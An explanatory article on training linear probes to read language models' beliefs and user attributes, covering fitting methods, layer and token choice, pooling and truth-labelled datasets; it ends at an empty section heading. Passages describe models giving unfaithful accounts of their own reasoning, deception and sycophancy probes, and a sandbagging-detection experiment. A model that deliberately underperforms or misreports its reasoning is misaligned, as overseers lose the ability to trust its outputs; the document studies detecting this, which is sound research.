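# Training probes to read a language model's beliefs, and the synthetic datasets used to train them

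## Activations, labels and the idea of a probe

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. To make its predictions, it computes many intermediate numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from these numbers. A truth probe predicts whether the sentence the model has just processed is true, and people hope to use it to detect when a model states something it has internally marked as false. A user-attribute probe predicts something about the person typing, such as age or education, so that users can see what a chatbot has assumed about them. Both kinds need thousands of training examples with known answers, and language models now write many of these examples.

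### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of computing steps called layers. It then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

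Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's list separately. In "The city of Paris is in France", nothing the model computes at "Paris" can depend on the word "France", so it can't depend on whether the sentence is true. At the full stop, the model can use the whole sentence.

A layer adds its result to what is already there and does not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For any one token it is a plain sum:

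residual stream after layer *n* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

All layers pass information to each other through this stream, and what one layer writes stays there until another deletes it. This makes the stream a natural place to measure. The list has a fixed length in each model, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Even a short text produces many activations, so anyone fitting a probe has to choose which layers and tokens to use. For example, OLMo 3 32B is an open model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. If it splits "The city of Paris is in France." into eight tokens, it computes 512 activations for the sentence, or about 2.6 million numbers.

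### One sentence through a probe

The Paris sentence follows a template that Marks and Tegmark used in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023): "The city of [city] is in [country]." They fed such sentences to Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the activation at layer 15 over the full stop. When they used the last word's activation instead, the main differences between sentences sometimes reflected only the word itself, so all the sentences ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

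The probe is a separate program that receives only that one activation, not the words. Training it does not change the language model. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

A linear probe, the most common kind, has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). For example, if an activation had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.2, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1, the total would be 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1.2) = 2.2, and the score would be about 0.90. With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe would classify this activation as "true". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction,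 the higher its score.

Training then compares the score with a label, the answer attached to the example, which is 1 for "The city of Paris is in France" and 0 for "The city of Chicago is in Canada". It adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure is the same for a user-attribute probe, where the example is a conversation and the label might be "adolescent".

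The labels for a truth probe come from sources such as an atlas or a dictionary, so they record whether each statement is true. The person training the probe usually wants to know whether the model takes the statement to be true. Marks and Tegmark narrow this gap by using simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very probably understand, such as the false "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If the model has beliefs at all, its beliefs about such statements should mostly match the facts, so the labels can stand in for them. Once trained, the probe has more interesting uses on statements where the model may be wrong or where its output may differ from what it believes.

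### Held-out examples, accuracy and AUROC

One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets contains 354 statements. A probe with 5,120 weights can almost always fit any labelling of so few statements, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training examples proves very little. Researchers therefore train the probe on part of the data and report how it does on the rest.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 4,000 synthetic conversations labeled with the user's age group. They trained probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the remaining 800, where the best probe was 98% accurate. They also used those 800 conversations to choose the best layer, which slightly inflates that accuracy.

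Accuracy is the share of examples on which the probe's prediction matches the label. It depends on the cutoff and on the mix of examples. If 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always returns "true" is 90% accurate. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe gives the true one the higher score. For example, if a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

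| | False statement, 0.6 | False statement, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| True statement, 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| True statement, 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Five points out of six give an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With a cutoff at 0.5, accuracy on the same scores is only 60%, because the statements scored 0.4 and 0.6 both fall on the wrong side. If every score were half as large, the probe would call all five statements false and its accuracy would drop to 40%, but the AUROC would stay the same. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with an excellent AUROC may still need a better cutoff to classify statements accurately.

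Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this interpretation of AUROC to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated brain scans from 58 healthy and 51 diseased patients, which gives 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient. A pair counts as one point if the reader rated the diseased patient's scan as more likely to be abnormal, and half a point if the ratings tied. The total was 2,642 points, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUROC of 0.893.

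### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea of a probe to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name came a year later, when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network. They compared the probes to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the end.

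Alain and Bengio explain this by noting that a linear probe measures how accessible information is to a very simple classifier, not how much information there is. A layer can only rework what it gets from the layers before it, so no layer can contain more information about the photograph than the pixels did. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code has at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

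The sentence "The city of Paris is in France" also contains enough information for anyone who knows some geography to tell whether it is true. A linear probe has no built-in knowledge of geography. If it correctly classifies sentences about cities that were not in its training data, the most likely explanation is that the language model has already computed something relevant to whether they are true, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Exactly what it has computed is still unclear. Belinkov found that researchers described successful probes in terms of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a model's representations, often without defining these words.

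### Why look inside at all

Chen and colleagues decided against simply asking the model because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, but the researchers found one path inside the model that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option always came first in the examples that a model saw. Models followed this pattern but generally justified their answers on other grounds.

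Self-reports do carry some information, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Other models had to predict how each would answer a slightly altered question, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of them misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Self-reports therefore need an independent check, because they are informative on average but badly wrong in perhaps one case in ten.

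Herrmann and Levinstein add a reason for probing that is unrelated to honesty. Researchers can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and offering a dollar if it turns out to be true. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers can record all of a model's activations, change them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a brain.

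### From decoding to belief

A model believes something, in the modest sense that probing needs, when it represents that thing as being so and relies on it in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the case of truth in much the same way: the model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to write. The claim that a probe reads beliefs then rests on a chain of inference:

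1. A probe can decode the label from the model's activations.
2. Therefore the model represents the property that the label names.
3. Therefore the model believes that the property holds.

Held-out accuracy directly measures only how well a probe can decode a label from the activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can do this well even when the model's own answers are no better than chance. The researchers disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, one in nine. Even before training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. An artificial disturbance is very different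 from a fact about Paris, but the same reasoning applies, because a network that has learned nothing can still pass along information about its input that a probe can find.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require that a representation not only carry information but also be capable of being wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so we can't identify the mistake as a misrepresentation by measuring information alone. It can also be unclear which property the model represents. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any practical set of statements, being true coincides with being "true and easily verifiable online", so a probe might have found either property.

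To believe something, a model must also use the information. Some require this even for representation. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, counts information as represented only if the system uses it for its task. On either view, decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it. For example, every layer could contain clear signs that the user is fourteen while the model answers exactly as it would answer an adult. A probe for age would still score well, but the model would have no belief about the user's age.

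## How a probe is fitted

Fitting a linear probe means finding its weights. Four common methods are logistic regression, the difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and contrast-consistent search. They can give quite different weights on the same data, even when the resulting probes classify equally well. Researchers also choose which layer and tokens to read, and this choice sometimes affects the result more than the method does.

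### Logistic regression

Write w·x for the weighted sum of an activation x. A logistic probe adds a constant b, which shifts the cutoff, and converts the total to a score p with the logistic function. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ℓ over the training examples + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

ℓ is −log p for an example with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example with label 0, so it is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The activation in the earlier example had a score of about 0.90, so ℓ would be 0.11 if its label were 1 and 2.3 if its label were 0.

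A computer starts with arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, because no formula gives the best weights directly. Each example influences a step in proportion to the gap between its score and its label, so examples whose scores are already close to their labels have little effect.

The term with λ is the L2 penalty, which increases the loss when the weights are large. The penalty matters because, with far more dimensions than examples, some linear probe almost always fits the training labels perfectly, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes. Doubling all the weights of such a probe moves every score closer to its label, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable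 Data* that the direction of the weights still approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes, but does so very slowly.

Researchers choose λ by convention or by trying several values. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used 10, a value taken from earlier work, after rescaling each entry of the activations to have mean 0 and variance 1. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tried six values from 0.000001 to 10,000 and chose 0.0001. Values of λ are hard to compare across papers because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the software averages or sums the loss over examples.

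A single logistic probe distinguishes only two classes. For attributes with more, Chen and colleagues used a one-versus-rest strategy. They divided age into four groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult) and trained four probes, each to tell one group from the other three. The predicted group is the one whose probe gives the highest score. The scores need not add up to 1. For example, a conversation might get 0.85 for "adolescent", 0.40 for "adult", 0.30 for "child" and 0.02 for "older adult". If the groups are equally large, each probe trains on three negative examples for every positive one.

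### Difference of means

A much simpler method is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

One way to fit a probe is to subtract the mean activation for false statements from the mean activation for true statements, which gives a direction pointing from the false class to the true class. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. It requires no search and has no settings to tune. The natural cutoff is halfway between the two means.

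Mass-mean probing ignores how the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from the 1930s, takes this into account:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. After subtracting the class mean from each activation, it measures how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which statements with the same label differ a lot.

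For an activation with 5,120 entries, Σ has about 26 million entries. If there are fewer training examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, because the examples do not vary in some directions. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry. Σ also describes only the dataset it came from, so Marks and Tegmark used the correction when they tested a probe on held-out statements from its own dataset, and plain mass-mean when they tested it on a different dataset.

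They also proved that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis find the same direction given unlimited data and two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. Plain mass-mean agrees with both only if the within-class variation is also equal in all directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In the truth datasets that Ying and colleagues studied, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

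### A worked example with six activations

Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical case in which logistic regression misses the direction along which a model represents truth. Six made-up activations with two entries each are enough to reproduce it. Suppose the model computes

activation = t(1, 0) + f(1, 1)

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated property, such as how famous the city is, with the value −2, 0 or 2. By construction, the model writes truth along the direction (1, 0). The last two columns give the weighted sum for two possible probes, and a positive sum means "true".

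| Statement | f | Activation | Sum with weights (1, 0) | Sum with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 (wrong) | 1 |
| True | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| True | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False | −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| False | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| False | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 (wrong) | −1 |

The mean of the true activations is (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), so mass-mean probing finds exactly the direction along which the model represents truth. But the resulting probe classifies only four of the six statements correctly, because f also affects the first entry. A true statement about an obscure city gets the same sum as a false one about a city of average fame.

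The second entry contains only f, so subtracting it from the first leaves t alone. The weights (1, −1) do this and classify all six statements correctly. They also give the widest possible gap between the classes, so logistic regression without a penalty converges to this direction. Linear discriminant analysis gives nearly the same direction. Σ has no inverse here, because the activations within each class vary only along (1, 1), but adding 0.1 to its diagonal gives a direction of about (1, −0.96).

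The strength of the penalty determines where logistic regression falls between these two answers. With λ = 0.01 in the formula above, the direction is about (1, −0.91), which still classifies all six examples correctly. With λ = 1, it is about (1, −0.25), which classifies only four correctly. As λ increases further, the direction approaches (1, 0). A strong penalty keeps all the weights small and all the scores near 0.5, so every example influences the weights about equally, and the sum of these influences points along the difference of means.

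Although (1, −1) is the better classifier, the model represents truth along (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the activation of a false statement gives the activation of a true statement with the same f. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's sum by the same amount but also lowers f by 1, as if the statement were about a more obscure city. This difference does not matter for detection, but it may matter for steering.

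The directions also differ in what happens when they are removed. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that if removing a single direction leaves a linear probe nothing to use, that direction must be the difference of means. If we set the first entry of all six activations to zero, the true and false statements become identical. If we instead remove the component along (1, −1), the sum of the two entries is unchanged, and a probe using that sum still classifies four of the six statements correctly.

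### How the methods compare on real activations

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B like the one in the worked example. Its probes predicted whether the model had followed the user or the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) when the two conflicted. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for linear discriminant analysis. The three methods also found clearly different directions, though this may be partly because each did best at a different layer.

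In other comparisons, the methods perform almost equally well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic and difference-of-means probes on medical questions written in several styles. The gaps were small except in one style, where the difference of means was better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC. To find the method that worked best across several kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues compared three of the methods on truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B and chose logistic regression.

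The difference of means seems to give more reproducible directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split a dataset in half, fitted a direction to each half and measured how well the two agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For English text in one model, read at the last token, agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. When the probes used the average over all tokens, the figures were 0.72 and 0.18. For Yoruba, agreement at the last token was low for both methods (0.11 and −0.02). Logistic regression probably gives less reproducible directions because many different sets of weights can separate a small dataset equally well, and it may pick a different one for each half. Anyone who interprets the direction itself, and not only the probe's predictions,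 should therefore check that fitting the probe to a new sample of data gives a similar direction.

### Fitting without truth labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which, unlike the methods so far, fits a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

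The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run the language model on both texts and record an activation for each. The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

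A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet this condition but be useless. The second term, the confidence loss, rules out that probe because this loss is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss alone would allow a probe that called every text false, but such a probe has a consistency loss of 1.

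For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both were 0.5, the total would be 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

In the worked example, suppose the two texts in each pair have the same f and opposite values of t. With the weights (1, 0), a pair with f = 2 gets sums of 3 and 1, so the probe would classify both texts as true, which is inconsistent. With (1, −1), every pair gets 1 and −1. So CCS would also favor a direction that separates the classes well over the one along which the model writes truth.

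The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe would have a loss of zero whether it was right about every question or wrong about every question. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and reported the better one, which uses a small amount of label information and prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%. They also proposed a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

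"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovers much, but not all, of what a linear probe can.

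In another test, Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This clearly misled only one model, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seemed to find right answers when the model gave wrong ones. The unusual format may have confused the model, rather than the false answers, because Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the more basic worry that the most prominent difference left between the two texts after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

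### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts. For each candidate layer, they fit a probe on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test part once. They then choose the layer with the best average result. They don't use the final test data to make this choice, so those data still give a fair estimate of how well the probe works.

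If the examples come in pairs, both members of a pair should go into the same part. Otherwise the probe could be trained on "The city of Paris is in France" and then tested on an almost identical sentence. Bajwa and Poesio kept pairs together when they searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They searched with difference-of-means probes because these are quick to compute, but this choice may slightly favor that method in later comparisons.

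Their best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute. Marks and Tegmark also found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in later layers for compound sentences such as "It is the case both that … and that …". For deception, the choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered, since AUROC was at least 0.996 at all of them.

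McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Layer 30 did slightly better in a later run, but they kept layer 31. Ying and colleagues checked every fifth layer of the same model and chose layer 33 for its performance on kinds of truth that the probe had not trained on. That makes sense if the probe is meant to work widely, but it makes the results on those same kinds of truth somewhat optimistic.

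The best layers in these studies are mostly near the middle, although the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' user-attribute probes generally increased with depth. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default but found that middle layers worked better in two of their models. They argue that the last layers are more closely tied to what the model is about to write, which is a disadvantage if the aim is to detect information that the model withholds or has been misled into omitting.

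### Finding the token with patching

Cross-validation can also help to choose a token, but it shows only where a probe works well. Marks and Tegmark used patching to find the places that affect the model's own TRUE or FALSE answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE as examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They made a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true.

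They first ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt, but replaced a single activation, at one token and one layer, with the saved one from the Toronto prompt. The model computed everything after that point from the replacement. They recorded how much this changed

log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

which compares the probabilities of the two possible next words. A large increase means that the activation contains something that affects whether the model calls the statement true. They repeated this for every token and layer.

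Three groups of activations mattered. The first, over the city's name, probably represents which city it is. The second, at the end of the prompt, already contains the answer, since converting these activations directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. These tokens come before the words that call for an answer, so they are a good place to look for a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore take the activations for their probes from the full stop, at the last layer in this group.

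The full stop is not always the right token to probe. In LLaMA-2-70B, the same test showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for translations of Spanish words. The patched prompts also required a verdict on the statement, whereas the probes read statements on their own, with no examples or request for a verdict. The model may process a statement less thoroughly when the prompt does not require a judgment.

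### Adding a sentence to the conversation

No single token in a conversation sums up the user's age, so Chen and colleagues created one. After the user's last message, they added the beginning of a chatbot reply, "I think the age of this user is", and read the activation at the last token, "is". The next word should be about age, so if the model can estimate the user's age, combining the relevant information at this token would help it predict that word. For the other attributes, they changed one word of the sentence.

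However, the added sentence may cause the model to work out something it would otherwise have ignored. A successful probe would then show that the model can estimate the user's age when the text calls for it, but not that it does so when writing an ordinary answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, which allows a comparison. Both columns give the best accuracy across layers.

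| Attribute | With the added sentence | End of the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% |

The added sentence improves accuracy by only two or three percentage points, so most of the information is available without it. The probes trained without it were also better for steering, so the best place to change an attribute may not be where it is easiest to read.

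The same technique can work for other properties. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a deception probe that reads activations after the added question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the added answer "No". CCS similarly adds "Yes" or "No" to a question and reads the activations at the last token.

### Combining many tokens

Researchers often combine, or pool, several tokens because no single one is the obvious choice. Suppose a text has T tokens, and the probe's weighted sum for token i is sᵢ. The table gives the most common pooling rules and their results for a four-token text with sums 0, 4, 0 and 0.

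| Rule | Formula | Result for 0, 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | 0 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T)/T | 1 |
| Maximum | the largest sᵢ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over k neighboring tokens | 2, if k = 2 |
| Softmax-weighted | a₁s₁ + … + a_T s_T, with aᵢ proportional to e^(sᵢ/φ) | 1.7, if φ = 5 |
| Attention | a₁(v·x₁) + … + a_T(v·x_T), with aᵢ proportional to e^(q·xᵢ) | 2.8, if v·xᵢ gives the sums above and the aᵢ are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 |

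In the last two rows, the aᵢ always add up to 1. Softmax weighting gives a result close to the maximum when φ is small and close to the mean when φ is large. Attention pooling learns two sets of weights from the training data. The first, q, determines how much each token counts, and the second, v, determines what it contributes. A token can therefore count heavily even if it is evidence against the label.

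"Maximum pooling" has two meanings. McKenzie and colleagues take the largest of the tokens' sums. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each entry across all tokens, builds a new activation from these values, and applies the probe to it. On sentences from business reporting, this second method was best for detecting social and governance topics, but using the last token was best for environmental ones. Mean pooling is unambiguous for a linear probe, because averaging the sums gives the same result as averaging the activations.

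McKenzie and colleagues compared all six rules in the table. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They then tested the probes on six datasets that differed from the training data. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax weighting was slightly ahead on the final test data. Mean pooling was strongest when there were few training examples. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did well mainly on one medical dataset, perhaps because a few specific words there indicated the correct answer.

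McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Attention inside the language model could in principle carry this information to the last token, but the poor results from probing that token suggest that the model does not reliably do so when nothing in the text calls for it. The sentence that Chen and colleagues add is another way to address this problem.

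The ranking does not hold for every property. Bajwa and Poesio tested each of several pooling rules with two fitting methods on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They confirmed the earlier result for high-stakes conversations of a new kind, where logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and 0.755 with attention, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe on the last token scored highest, at 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest.

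The data probably explain this result. Each reply about a user's claim followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and honest and sycophantic replies differed only near the end. Averaging over the whole reply mixed one informative word with many that were the same in both. Attention pooling remained competitive because it could learn which token to use. In one example, the repeated answer received 38% of the total weight. A template can make one pooling rule look better than it would be on natural replies.

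Length causes similar problems. If ten tokens in a request each have a sum of 5 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.5 for a request of 100 tokens but only 0.005 for one of 10,000. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but attention pooling produced too many false alarms on long inputs. They got better results on these inputs by replacing its weighted average with a maximum, so that harmless text could not dilute a short harmful passage. A maximum is still sensitive to length, because a longer text has more tokens that might score high by accident.

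Pooling can even change the direction of a result, as an experiment in a 2026 forum post shows. Probes were trained on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to detect lies in role-played dialogues, then tested on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. In some answers, a larger model had deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, so the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Averaging over only the last four tokens gave 0.577, slightly better than chance.

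The author then replaced every response with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the chosen answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 with whole-response pooling, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 with the last four tokens. Whether standardizing the format helped or hurt therefore depended on the pooling rule, which a test of only one rule would have missed.

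The difference between the two changes was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.45, and it barely changed after the author corrected an error in how the training dialogues were formatted. The cause of the difference is less clear, because each pooling rule had its own probe, so changing the rule changed the probe's weights as well as the tokens it read, and because the fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as its formatting. In an earlier trial with Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different family, the fixed sentence made almost no difference to whole-response pooling.

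## Statements with known truth values

Every training example for a truth probe needs a ground-truth label, which is the answer the researcher treats as correct. The label can come from facts about the world, such as the location of Paris. It can come from an instruction, as when a researcher tells the model to lie and labels the reply as dishonest. It can also come from the model's own earlier answer. In that case, the researcher asks a question plainly, asks it again under pressure, and labels the second answer by whether it matches the first.

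Suppose a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia. The three sources then disagree about its answers.

| What happens | Label from the facts | Label from the instruction | Label from the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly, the model answers "Sydney" | False | Honest | Honest |
| Told to lie, it answers "Canberra" | True | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| A user insists on Canberra, and the model agrees | True | Honest | Dishonest |

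### Statements the model almost certainly knows

Labels based on whether a statement is true match the model's beliefs only where those beliefs are correct. Suppose the model's beliefs are correct for 80% of the statements in a dataset and random for the rest. The labels then match its beliefs 90% of the time, so a probe that read those beliefs perfectly would be only 90% accurate against the labels. A probe that used some other clue to the labels could score higher.

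Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wanted statements with clear answers that would have appeared in the model's training data. They could not find a suitable dataset, so they built one of 6,084 sentences.

| Topic | Sentences | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | True |
| Inventions | 876 | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language | True |
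| Chemical elements | 930 | Indium is in the Lanthanide group | False |
| Animals | 1,008 | The llama has a diet of herbivore | True |
| Companies | 1,200 | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States | True |
| Scientific facts | 612 | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density | False |

For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table of facts with one row per item. Hydrogen's row lists its atomic number as 1, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true. For the false version, they took the number from another row, such as 34, and drew again if the two values matched. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned were dropped.

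Azaria and Mitchell also had a language model, OPT-6.7B, write 245 statements, which three judges labeled after searching the web. The judges agreed almost 98% of the time, but some labels were doubtful. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. Sentences made from a table rarely have this problem, because the researcher decides in advance what would make them true.

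When Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy at the best layer was 92% on statements about cities but only 69% on statements about chemical elements. They suspect the model's training text covered cities more thoroughly. If so, part of the gap reflects how much the model learned about each topic rather than how well a probe can detect it.

One remedy is to test the model's knowledge first. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) asked LLaMA-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully about Azaria and Mitchell's statements, and kept only those for which the model gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.85. The paper then used these to study the much larger LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which should know whatever the small model knows. But such a filter keeps the easiest statements, for which it is hardest to tell "true" from "widely believed".

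The labels must also be correct. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe learns to predict the label, even when the label is wrong. The dataset's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which many textbooks repeat but which is not clearly true. If enough labels repeat textbook errors, a probe for "many textbooks say this" will score higher than a probe for truth.

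### Why the datasets needed negation

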